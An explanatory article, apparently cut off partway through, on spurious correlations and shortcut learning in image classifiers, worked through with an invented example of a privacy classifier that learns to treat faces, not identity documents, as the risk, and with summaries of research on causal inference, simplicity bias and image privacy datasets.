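# Spurious correlation between co-occurring objects in image classifiers, and how it misplaces risk

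## Association and cause, worked through on a face and an identity card

An image classifier automatically sorts pictures under labels such as "cat" or "unsafe to publish". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to a large collection of labelled pictures. A network fitted this way comes to rely on visible things that tend to accompany a label, including some that aren't part of what the label describes. For example, a classifier may identify cows by the grass that often appears with them. It then works well on pictures of cows in fields but can fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between the grass and the label "cow" a spurious correlation.

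The problem is more serious when the label is a risk, because a website may use the score to block a photo, or a phone may use it to offer to blur part of one. If the score depends on the wrong object, harmless photos get blocked, dangerous ones get through, and the blur may cover the wrong part of the image.

Passports and identity cards carry a portrait, and people often hold them next to their own face for the camera, so a photo of an identity document nearly always shows a face. A classifier trained on such photos can end up treating the face as the risk. This example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

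### What training does, and what a confidence score means

Fitting starts with a training set of pictures, each labeled with the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, the answer is 1 or 0, and the network outputs a confidence score v between 0 and 1 for each picture. A loss function turns the score into a penalty. The usual one, cross-entropy, gives a penalty of log(1/v) when the answer is 1 and log(1/(1 − v)) when it is 0. A score of 0.9 on a risky photo gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 on the same photo gives 2.3. The fitting procedure then adjusts the network's numbers, step by step, to reduce the average penalty over the training set.

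This is standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss, not danger. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as choosing the model θ with the lowest average loss over the training pairs (x, y), where x is the picture and y its label. The formula has no term for why the model gets an answer right.

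The network's score looks like a probability because of the loss used in training. Suppose that 40 of every 100 photos that look alike to the network are risky. If it gives them all the score v, the average loss is 0.4 log(1/v) + 0.6 log(1/(1 − v)). The slope of that expression is (v − 0.4)/(v(1 − v)), which is zero only at v = 0.4. Raising the score above 0.4 adds more loss on the harmless photos than it removes on the risky ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, call a loss with this property "proper". Of all possible predictors, the one that minimises a proper loss outputs the true frequency of the label given the picture.

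A predictor is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 40% of the photos scored 0.4 are risky. Training does not guarantee this, because it searches a limited family of models and may stop short of the best one. Błasiok and colleagues give a small counterexample in which logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, minimises cross-entropy but is badly calibrated, although a constant score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the same data. Large modern image networks tend to be better calibrated than the previous generation. Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful, since a program that gave every photo the average risk would be calibrated but could not distinguish risky photos from safe ones.

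So a score of 0.4 is the frequency of the label among similar-looking pictures. It doesn't identify which object in the picture makes the label true.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) separates the core features of an input, which determine its label, from spurious features, which do not. In a photo labeled "identity-theft risk", the core feature is the readable document. The face beside it is a spurious feature because it appears with the label in the training photos but does not make the label true. The statistical link between face and label is a spurious correlation, and it can weaken or reverse in photos from another source.

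A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. It works on data like the training set and fails when the correlation changes. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), illustrates this with a toy network that tells stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that training set, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people intended the network to use shape. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when position no longer matched the kind of shape, because it had learned the position rule.

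The shortcut also depended on the network's design. The network in that experiment was fully connected, so each unit took input from every point of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

The usual test of a classifier would have missed the problem. Engineers train the model on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. A random split gives both parts the same correlations, so a rule about position scores as well as a rule about shape. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that average accuracy on such a split overestimates how well the model will do elsewhere.

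A finer check splits the test pictures into groups that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as documents without a face. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, using a standard network trained to tell blond hair from dark. Most of the blond people in the collection are women, and blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Average accuracy on the test pictures was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

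### Ten thousand invented photographs

This example uses 10,000 photos. A photo is labelled "risky" if a stranger could use it for identity theft, in practice by reading a document in it. The label doesn't cover whether a recognisable face is itself a privacy risk. Every photo with a document is risky. So are 2% of the others, with or without a face, because they show some other identifying detail, such as a name and address on a parcel.

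| What the photo shows | Photos | Risky photos |
|---|---|---|
| Document and face | 950 | 950 |
| Document only | 50 | 50 |
| Face only | 3,000 | 60 |
| Neither | 6,000 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,180 |

The vertical bar in P(risk | face) means "given", so the expression is the share of photos showing a face that are risky. Of the 3,950 photos that show a face, 950 + 60 = 1,010 are risky.

P(risk | face) = 1,010 / 3,950 = 25.6%

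P(risk | no face) = (50 + 120) / 6,050 = 2.8%

A photo with a face is nine times as likely to be risky as a photo without one, but this comparison alone doesn't show that faces make photos risky.

The face makes no difference to the risk once the document is held fixed. Among photos with a document, the risk is 100% whether or not a face appears, and among photos without a document, it is 2% either way. The whole ninefold gap arises because 24% of the face photos contain a document (950 of 3,950), compared with under 1% of the faceless ones (50 of 6,050).

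### Setting the face by hand

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, has a notation for the difference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or seeing, which covers how seeing X changes the probability of Y, written P(y | x). The next is intervention, or doing, which covers what happens to Y if someone sets X, written P(y | do(x)). The top level is counterfactuals, which cover how a particular case would have turned out had something been different. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of passive observation can settle a question about doing without assumptions about what causes what.

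In the example, P(risk | face) is the probability of risk among photos in which a face happens to appear. P(risk | do(face)) is the probability of risk if someone made sure every photo contained a face and changed nothing else, so that adding a face would not also add an identity card.

When a third variable Z affects both X and Y, and is the only thing that does, Pearl's adjustment formula gives the effect of an intervention from ordinary data:

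P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

Here Z is the document, which is present in 10% of all photos:

P(risk | do(face)) = 100% × 0.10 + 2% × 0.90 = 11.8%

P(risk | do(no face)) = 100% × 0.10 + 2% × 0.90 = 11.8%

Both results equal the overall share of risky photos, 1,180 in 10,000, so adding or removing faces does not change the risk. P(risk | face) is calculated the same way but with different weights. It weights the document cases by 24%, their share among face photos, while P(risk | do(face)) weights them by 10%, their share among all photos.

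The data cannot show whether the formula applies. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the textbook conditions, which are that the variables in the adjustment must not be consequences of X and must block every "backdoor path", meaning every route by which some other influence reaches both X and Y. In an invented example, we can stipulate that both conditions hold. With real data, Pearl notes, a diagram in which Z affects X and Y and X may affect Y has no testable implications. The answer therefore depends entirely on the assumptions behind the diagram.

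Standard training supplies no such assumptions. A classifier trained only to predict a label from what appears with it is an associative model, which does not represent what causes what. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly puts supervised learning, which includes image classifiers, at the level of seeing in its table of the three levels. A bigger network or a cleverer loss function does not move a classifier up a level as long as the training objective depends only on the observed data.

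### A correlation in the data that the model may ignore

An associative model does not necessarily treat the face as a danger. If the network recognises documents perfectly, its best possible score is 100% with a document and 2% without, whether or not a face is present. A model that ignores faces can therefore achieve the lowest average loss, even though the correlation remains in the data, at 25.6% against 2.8%.

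Goyal, Feder and colleagues make this distinction the centre of *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They imagine a collection of street photos in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. A good enough classifier may still recognise bicycles by the bicycle. The way to find out is to edit the cars out of the pictures and run the classifier again. If the bicycle score barely moves, the model was not using the cars. Their measure, the causal concept effect, is the average score with the concept put in minus the average score with the concept taken out:

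CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output on image I, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not.

The researchers tested the idea on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the biased version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training pictures, the network still gave the same answer when the researchers flipped a bar's colour, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular explanation method that works from correlations, wrongly gave colour an importance of 1.0 on the same network.

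The edited picture in such a test is a counterfactual image, a copy in which one element has been removed, added or replaced. The logic is older than image classifiers. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, describes a well-known hiring study in which science faculty received the same résumé under the name John or Jennifer. They favoured John, and because the résumés were otherwise identical, only the name could account for the difference.

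*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested how often text classifiers depend on patterns that correlate with the answer in their training data. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava picked out ten such surface patterns, then had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. BERT, an older language network, depended on nine of the ten, and its successor RoBERTa on six. Neither model used one pattern (an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second), although it had an odds ratio of 10 with its label, far above chance. The rewrites are imperfect interventions, since removing one pattern can disturb others. Even so, the two models learned to depend on different sets of patterns from the same data, which a table of correlations could not have shown.

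In many cases, an image classifier really does depend on a spurious feature. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) reports a test of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that added noise to one region of a picture at a time. For 34 of the 93 kinds of object with at least one known spurious feature, noise over some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise over some core feature.

### When the model misses some of the documents

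A network is unlikely to recognize every document, because cards lie at an angle, fingers cover them, and print blurs. Suppose the network detects 60% of documents, with no false alarms, and is equally likely to miss a document whether or not a face is present. Suppose also that it detects faces without error.

It then finds 600 documents, and these photos can safely score 100%. The other 9,400 photos show no document as far as the network can tell, but 400 of them contain one: 380 with a face and 20 without. Among photos with no detected document, the figures are:

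With a face: (380 + 60) / (380 + 3,000) = 440 / 3,380 = 13.0%

Without a face: (20 + 120) / (20 + 6,000) = 140 / 6,020 = 2.3%

These are the best possible predictions from what the network has to go on. The face now deserves weight in the score, because it stands in for the documents that the network missed. A model that ignored faces would have to give all 9,400 photos the same score, 6.2%, and its average cross-entropy loss over the 10,000 photos would be 0.218. The model that uses faces gets it down to 0.197, about 9% lower. Standard training rewards that difference. (Whether gradient descent, the usual fitting procedure, actually arrives at this best division of weight between two features is another matter.)

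The resulting predictor is calibrated, so exactly 13.0% of the photos it scores at 13.0% are risky. But its score does not reflect what causes the risk. Adding a face to a photo with no detected document raises the score from 2.3% to 13.0% but does not make the photo any riskier.

Statisticians call this trap residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together because heat drives both. The raw correlation is .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to nearly zero (−.02). But if the analyst has only people's rough ratings of how hot the day felt, controlling for those leaves a correlation of .33, and ice cream sales still appear to predict drowning.

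The same pattern appears in the photos. The raw gap between photos with a face and photos without one is 22.8 percentage points. Adjusting for whether a document is actually present removes the gap. Adjusting instead for the network's imperfect detections gives 18.2% for photos with a face and 8.2% for photos without, leaving a ten-point gap that the face appears to cause.

More data would not help, because a million photos from the same source would only make the figures of 13.0% and 2.3% more precise. In Westfall and Yarkoni's analysis, larger samples raise the chance of the false conclusion because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. A network that caught 95% of the documents would remove most of the face's effect on the score, even if nobody told the model what causes what. The score for an undetected document would then be 3.5% with a face and 2.0% without.

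Forbidding the model to use the face has drawbacks, because removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. Khani and Liang list noisy core features as one known reason for this, and they show that accuracy can fall even when the core features contain all the information needed. In one of their experiments, a model predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and removing hair colour as a cue made it more sensitive to earrings.

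### Flagging at ten per cent

A score has no effect until someone sets a rule for acting on it. Suppose the software flags every photo that scores 10% or more. A threshold this low makes sense when missing a document is worse than giving a needless warning. The rule catches all 600 detected documents, but it also flags all 3,380 photos that show a face and no detected document.

The classifier does well on documents, catching 980 of 1,000 (98%) and missing only the 20 without a face. But it also flags every harmless photo of a person in the collection, which adds 2,940 false alarms.

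| Group | Photos | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, with a face | 1,010 | 1,010 (100%) |
| Risky, no face | 170 | 30 (18%) |
| Harmless, with a face | 2,940 | 0 (0%) |
| Harmless, no face | 5,880 | 5,880 (100%) |

Average accuracy is 69.2%, and worst-group accuracy is zero. These figures depend heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the software would flag only the 600 detected documents, and the face would still affect the score but never change a decision. A shortcut that looks harmless at one threshold can determine decisions at another, even if the model stays the same.

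If the face is ruled out as evidence, only the 600 detected documents are flagged, as before. That removes all 2,940 false alarms but lets 380 more documents through. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed document is compared with a needless flag, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

### When fewer documents come with a face

The 98% figure depends on how people photograph their documents. The software catches every document that appears with a face and 60% of those that appear without one. If 950 of 1,000 documents appear with a face and 50 without, it catches 950 + 30 = 980. Now suppose people start to photograph their cards flat on a desk with a thumb over the portrait, so that half of the 1,000 documents show no face. If nothing else changes, including the model, the software catches 500 + 300 = 800, or 80%. The number of missed documents rises from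 20 to 200, and the number of false alarms does not fall.

The same change also makes the model poorly calibrated. Among photos with a face and no detected document, 260 of 3,200 (8.1%) are now risky, but the model still predicts 13.0%. Among photos with neither, 320 of 6,200 (5.2%) are risky, but the model predicts 2.3%. It overestimates the risk in the first group and underestimates it in the second. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes the same pattern in a chest X-ray classifier, with the tube of a chest drain in the role of the face.

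The two errors nearly cancel in the average. Over all 10,000 photos, the mean score is 11.6% and the true share of risky photos is 11.8%, so comparing only these two figures would not reveal either error.

This suggests testing whether a model stays calibrated across several sources of data. Wald, Feder and Greenfeld (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions such a model is free of spurious correlations. The photos show why that is plausible. A model that gives one score for "face" and a different one for "no face" can't be calibrated in both collections, because the correct scores are 13.0% and 2.3% in the first and 8.1% and 5.2% in the second. A model that ignores the face and gives 6.2% to every photo without a detected document is calibrated in both. The test requires data from at least two sources in which the correlation differs,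 which a developer whose photos all come from one app may not have.

### A wrong score and a wrong remedy

The harm described so far comes from the score. A portrait with no document in it scores 13.0% and is flagged, while a card on a desk, if the detector misses it, scores 2.3% and passes. Comparing the scores with what is in the photos reveals both errors.

A second harm can occur even when the score is correct. A woman holds up her passport, the network detects it, and the photo scores 100%, as it should. To act on the score, the software needs a risk attribution, which identifies the element in the image that accounts for the score. If it bases this on correlations, it may pick the face, just as the correlation-based method picked the colour of the bars. It would then blur her face and leave the passport number readable. Accuracy tests would not catch this error, because the prediction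 was correct.

Where the model itself leans on the face, even a careful attribution goes astray. Take a man holding an identity card that the detector misses, and make counterfactual images of the photo:

| Version of the photo | Model's score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 100% |
| Face blurred | 2.3% | 100% |
| Card covered | 13.0% | 2% |
| Both | 2.3% | 2% |

The middle column correctly shows that the face changes the model's score and the card does not. The danger, shown in the right-hand column, depends instead on the card. Testing counterfactual images on the classifier alone can fill in only the middle column. Filling in the right-hand column requires knowledge of the world, in this case that thieves use document numbers.

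Software that judged its repairs by the model's own score would make things worse here. If it blurred the face in all 3,380 photos that show a face and no detected document, the number of risky photos estimated from the scores would fall from 440 to 79. The actual number would still be 440, but those photos would no longer be flagged. The correct repair can also look like a failure. Covering the card in a photo where the detector found it lowers the score from 100% to 13.0%, which is still above the threshold, so the face keeps the photo flagged even though it is now safe.

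## Why training settles on the easier feature

In the worked example, training gave the face weight in the score because the network missed 40% of the documents. But networks also rely on a spurious feature when the core feature is clearly visible and predicts the label better. In those cases the cause is the training procedure, which builds up some features much faster than others and nearly stops once the network classifies the training pictures correctly.

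### Two features that always appear together

A linear model multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose it has two inputs, one that is 1 if the photo shows a face and another that is 0.2 if it shows a document. The face has the stronger signal because it fills much of the frame, while the print on a card changes few pixels. Every risky photo in this training set shows both, and the correct output for it is 1. Every harmless photo shows neither, and the correct output is 0. Both weights start at zero.

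Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the weight's input. Harmless photos have inputs of zero, so they change nothing. A risky photo always adds five times as much to the face's weight as to the document's. The two weights therefore stay in the ratio 5 to 1 throughout, as c and 0.2c, and the output on a risky photo is

c × 1 + 0.2c × 0.2 = 1.04c

The error reaches zero when 1.04c = 1, so c = 0.96. The face then supplies 96% of the output and the document 4%, so a document on its own scores 0.04.

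A stronger signal makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight, so a fivefold difference in strength becomes a 25-fold difference in contribution. A weight of 0 on the face and 5 on the document would fit the training photos just as well, and would also classify every faceless document correctly. But gradient descent from zero arrives at the smallest weights that fit, which rules out a weight as large as 5.

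### What a few exceptions change

Now suppose that 5% of the documents appear without a face. Only one pair of weights fits every photo, 0 for the face and 5 for the document, and gradient descent will eventually reach it. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, a photo showing both features passes a score of 0.5 after 7 steps, while a document alone takes about 3,400 steps. The delay is long because the exceptions are rare, their signal is weak, and each increase in the document's weight makes the other 95% of photos score too high until the face's weight comes down.

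Harmless portraits speed this up only somewhat. In the worked example's 10,000 photos, excluding the few that are risky for other reasons, the 3,000 harmless portraits keep the face's weight to about 0.23 after 100 steps. But a document alone still scores only 0.03 at that point, and takes about 2,200 steps to pass 0.5.

The losses used for classification slow the correction further. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers trained on deliberately easy tasks with the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature takes only two values and enters the model as a separate input. The spurious feature's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training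 time, even when the ideal classifier would not use the spurious feature at all. Halving this relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. A stronger correlation makes the decline even slower.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average of the data, including the spurious correlation. By the time the examples that break the correlation could undo this, the loss is small and so are the steps.

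To isolate the effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of a set of images and added an artificial cue, such as a coloured line, that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The duplicates added no new information and did not change the ideal decision boundary, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one.

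### When the easier feature is the worse predictor

Features also differ in how complicated a rule they require. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even where a more complicated one would do better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie on one side of it and all the negative examples on the other. If positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six pieces.

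For a test on images, the researchers joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small colour photo from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pairs all reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' outputs no longer indicated the class, but shuffling the photos had essentially no effect. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the two apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photos.

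The digit was the slightly better predictor in that test, so relying on it was reasonable. A second experiment made the simple feature the worse predictor. The data had 50 numerical features. A single threshold on one of them gave the right class 95% of the time, and a seven-band rule on any of the others gave it every time. Small fully connected networks used only the single-threshold feature and scored about 95% on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and two other training settings did not help, but the same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed that feature.

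Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, but they only hypothesize that spurious features in real photos are "simple" in their sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of this kind use artificial pictures because the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in a picture assembled from parts.

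*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to describing photographs by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, which depends partly on its size in the picture. Some reliance on a less predictive feature can be correct, so the researchers measure how much more each network relies on it than the best possible classifier for the same data would.

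In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. When both colours were correct 90% of the time, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the model relied too much on the circle even if its colour was less reliable than the square's.

Linear models showed little of this bias because the two features in these experiments disagreed often enough for a linear model to set both weights correctly. This is consistent with the 96-to-4 split, since the features in that calculation rarely or never disagreed. A nonlinear network can go wrong in either case. Adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias, and deeper networks had more of it.

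Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for how availability and predictivity trade off. In a very wide network with one nonlinear layer, the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is availability and μ is a number that rises with predictivity. If a is set to the signal strengths, 1 for the face and 0.2 for the document, then a face that matches the label 60% of the time (μ = 0.25) has about as much influence as a document that matches it 90% of the time (μ = 1.28). The derivation relies on several approximations, so these figures are only a rough guide.

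The two properties are also hard to separate in practice. The 2026 paper *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures availability directly from a network's early behaviour and finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises. But networks do not always learn spurious features first. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos whose backgrounds usually match the kind of bird, the network learned a second shortcut later than the true label, and the measure did not detect it.

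### Learning that stops once the answer is right

With cross-entropy, a risky photo that scores v updates the weights in proportion to 1 − v. This factor is 0.5 at a score of 0.5 and 0.01 once the face has raised the score to 0.99, so the document's weight then gets a fiftieth of the update it got before. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this gradient starvation. In the paper's model, the most frequent features use up the gradient, and the network learns the rarer ones more slowly.

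*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a two-class problem when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, for a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model.

Their best-known test asks a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when the digits are coloured. The colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training data. When the researchers reversed the colours for the test, a network with standard training was 23.7% accurate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a quarter of the labels in the dataset are deliberately wrong. A rule based on shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, so colour was the better predictor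 during training.

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the weaker feature's learning from depending on the stronger one's. Accuracy with the colours reversed rose to 68.4%. The network had still learned the colours, since on blank coloured images it did as badly as the standard one, at 9.4%. But it had also learned the shapes, and it usually classified by shape when the two conflicted. The researchers tuned the penalty on the reversed-colour data, which a developer could not do without knowing how the correlation will change. On the CelebA hair-colour task, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83% and lowered average accuracy by three points.

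Recent theory no longer requires the network to be almost linear. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse how a small nonlinear network learns under ordinary gradient descent on small batches. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries agree, so neither is informative alone. The third entry matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases.

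They prove that the network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, the growth of this entry then suppresses learning of the real rule. Accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to zero on exceptions, even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the real rule without the third entry.

In their simulations with a larger share of exceptions, λ, part of the network began to learn the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example perfectly. It still kept the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons. For a single idealised neuron, they derive that the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the spurious one has settled. This rate is about three times as high with 5% exceptions as with 1%. They have a full proof only for the extreme case in which λ shrinks towards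 zero.

### Fitting the exceptions by memory

Longer training eventually removes statistical skew, but not a second effect that Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. Given unlimited time, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary with a fixed margin. Those weights have to be larger when there are more examples, probably because a larger set contains more that are hard to classify. Classifying all the documents by their core feature therefore takes large weights. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier uses the face for most documents and the core feature only for the few without a face.

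Using the spurious feature allows smaller core weights, so on these easy tasks training gives the spurious feature a weight of at least 1 − 2√r. Here r is the size of the core weights needed to classify the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples. If r is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6, which is enough to misclassify the ordinary examples closest to the decision boundary when the spurious feature reverses.

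A large network can also fit an exception by memorising accidental details of that one picture. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested how this depends on network size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). For the CelebA hair-colour task, they trained versions of a small image network, ResNet-10, from 1 to 96 units wide. The narrowest had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. In networks wide enough to fit every training picture, that error exceeded 60%, although average error improved. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a model too small to fit all the training data and 42.4% for models that could.

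These figures come from training in which the researchers gave every group equal total weight. The experiment shows that a large model can cancel the benefit of this reweighting, because it fits the heavily weighted exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones. It doesn't show that making an ordinary classifier bigger makes it worse, since worst-group error under standard training was high at every size.

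Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise. They prove a version of this for a linear model in which the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one and at most one example in 2,001 is an exception to the spurious correlation. They also tried discarding pictures until all the groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. Large networks trained on the remaining pictures had a worst-group error of only 15.1%.

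For the identity cards, the proposal's answer depends on the harmless photos. Suppose again that the network can detect 600 of the 1,000 documents. A rule based on documents then leaves 400 to memorise, while a rule based on faces leaves the 50 faceless documents and the 3,000 harmless portraits. The document rule leaves far fewer examples, so memorisation does not favour the face in that collection. If the developer had instead gathered harmless photos of landscapes and furniture, the face rule would leave only 50 examples to memorise, and memorisation would favour the face.

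### Pretrained networks and other training methods

Most of this theory describes small networks that start from random weights, but developers often start from a network pretrained on a large, general collection of images. Such a network already responds to many kinds of object, so its earlier training has partly determined which features the classifier will rely on.

Some of the results carry over to pretrained networks. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on bird photos in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour brought accuracy back up. They saw the same pattern in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa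 and colleagues also used pretrained image features, but varied the size of only the classifier on top of them. The proofs about simplicity bias and starvation have no such direct support. If a pretrained network already represents both the face and the document, the fault may lie mainly in how its last layer weighs them, which is the assumption behind retraining only that layer.

The training algorithm also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. On an artificial task with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one, a three-layer network trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and had higher test accuracy, while one trained with the plain method relied heavily on the spurious feature. Adam does not always help, however. In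 a toy problem of Pezeshki and colleagues, a network could separate two classes of points using only their horizontal position, and switching to Adam did not make it use the vertical position as well.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues for larger learning rates when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious feature does not. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) instead blocks the directions in which the network has already learned most, so that further training has to find other features. This worked on a difficult artificial test, but the paper notes that no generic solution to simplicity bias is known.

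Ordinary testing gives developers little reason to look for a shortcut, because a shortcut can lower the error on new data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this effect for a class of regression models. Balancing the data also doesn't remove every disadvantage. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on a group of images that is more complex for it, even when all groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut.

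### What this means for the identity card

Availability explains why the face gains weight first. The two-feature calculation explains why a card lying alone on a desk gets a low score. Gradient starvation explains why the network's document detector may stay poor after the face has pushed the training scores close to 1. Gradient starvation, rather than bad lighting or fingers over the print, could also be why the network missed 40% of documents in the worked example.

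When the training set contains some faceless cards, a developer can check how the network scores them. Low scores point to statistical skew, and more training or more such cards should help. If the network scores them correctly but fails on new faceless cards, it has probably either memorised them, as a large network can, or settled on the low-norm combination of weights behind geometric skew, and longer training would do little.

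The 2,940 false alarms on portraits came from missed documents and a low threshold, even though the portraits in the training set had reduced the weight the classifier gave to a face. A developer whose harmless training photos contain almost no people could get the same false alarms even at a high threshold, because hardly anything in the training set would have reduced that weight.

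## Image privacy classifiers that respond to people

An image privacy classifier labels a photo "private" or "public" before its owner posts it, so that an app can warn about the private ones. This is the closest real task to the identity-card example, although "private" covers far more than identity theft. Several of these classifiers rely largely on whether a photo shows a person, and they miss most private photos of documents. How much of a mistake this is depends on what the people who labelled the training photos meant by "private".

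### How the training photos got their labels

Most of this research uses three collections of photos. The oldest, PicAlert, holds 37,535 pictures that people posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr in early 2010. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) describes how 81 people, aged 10 to 59, labelled them in a kind of game, five photos at a time, as public, private or undecidable. The instructions defined private photos as those to do with "the private sphere" and gave self-portraits, family, friends and the home as examples. Photos containing an object that the labeller wouldn't show to the whole world, such as a private email, also counted as private.

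Three of those four examples are pictures of people, so it is unsurprising that 63% of PicAlert's private photos contain people (Stoidis and Cavallaro, 2022, *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor*). Proving a correlation would also require knowing the share of public photos that contain people.

PrivacyAlert is newer and smaller, with about 6,800 Flickr photos from 2011 to 2021. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled them on a four-step scale, which the published version reduces to private and public. The workers had to imagine that they had taken each photo, were about to post it, and knew the people in it. They therefore judged portraits of strangers as if they showed friends, which probably made them more likely to answer "private".

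The released PrivacyAlert dataset also overrepresents private photos. About a tenth of the 20,000 photos labeled for it were private, compared with a quarter of the subset that was released. A model that is well calibrated on the released photos would predict that a quarter of all photos are private, which is too high for the larger pool.

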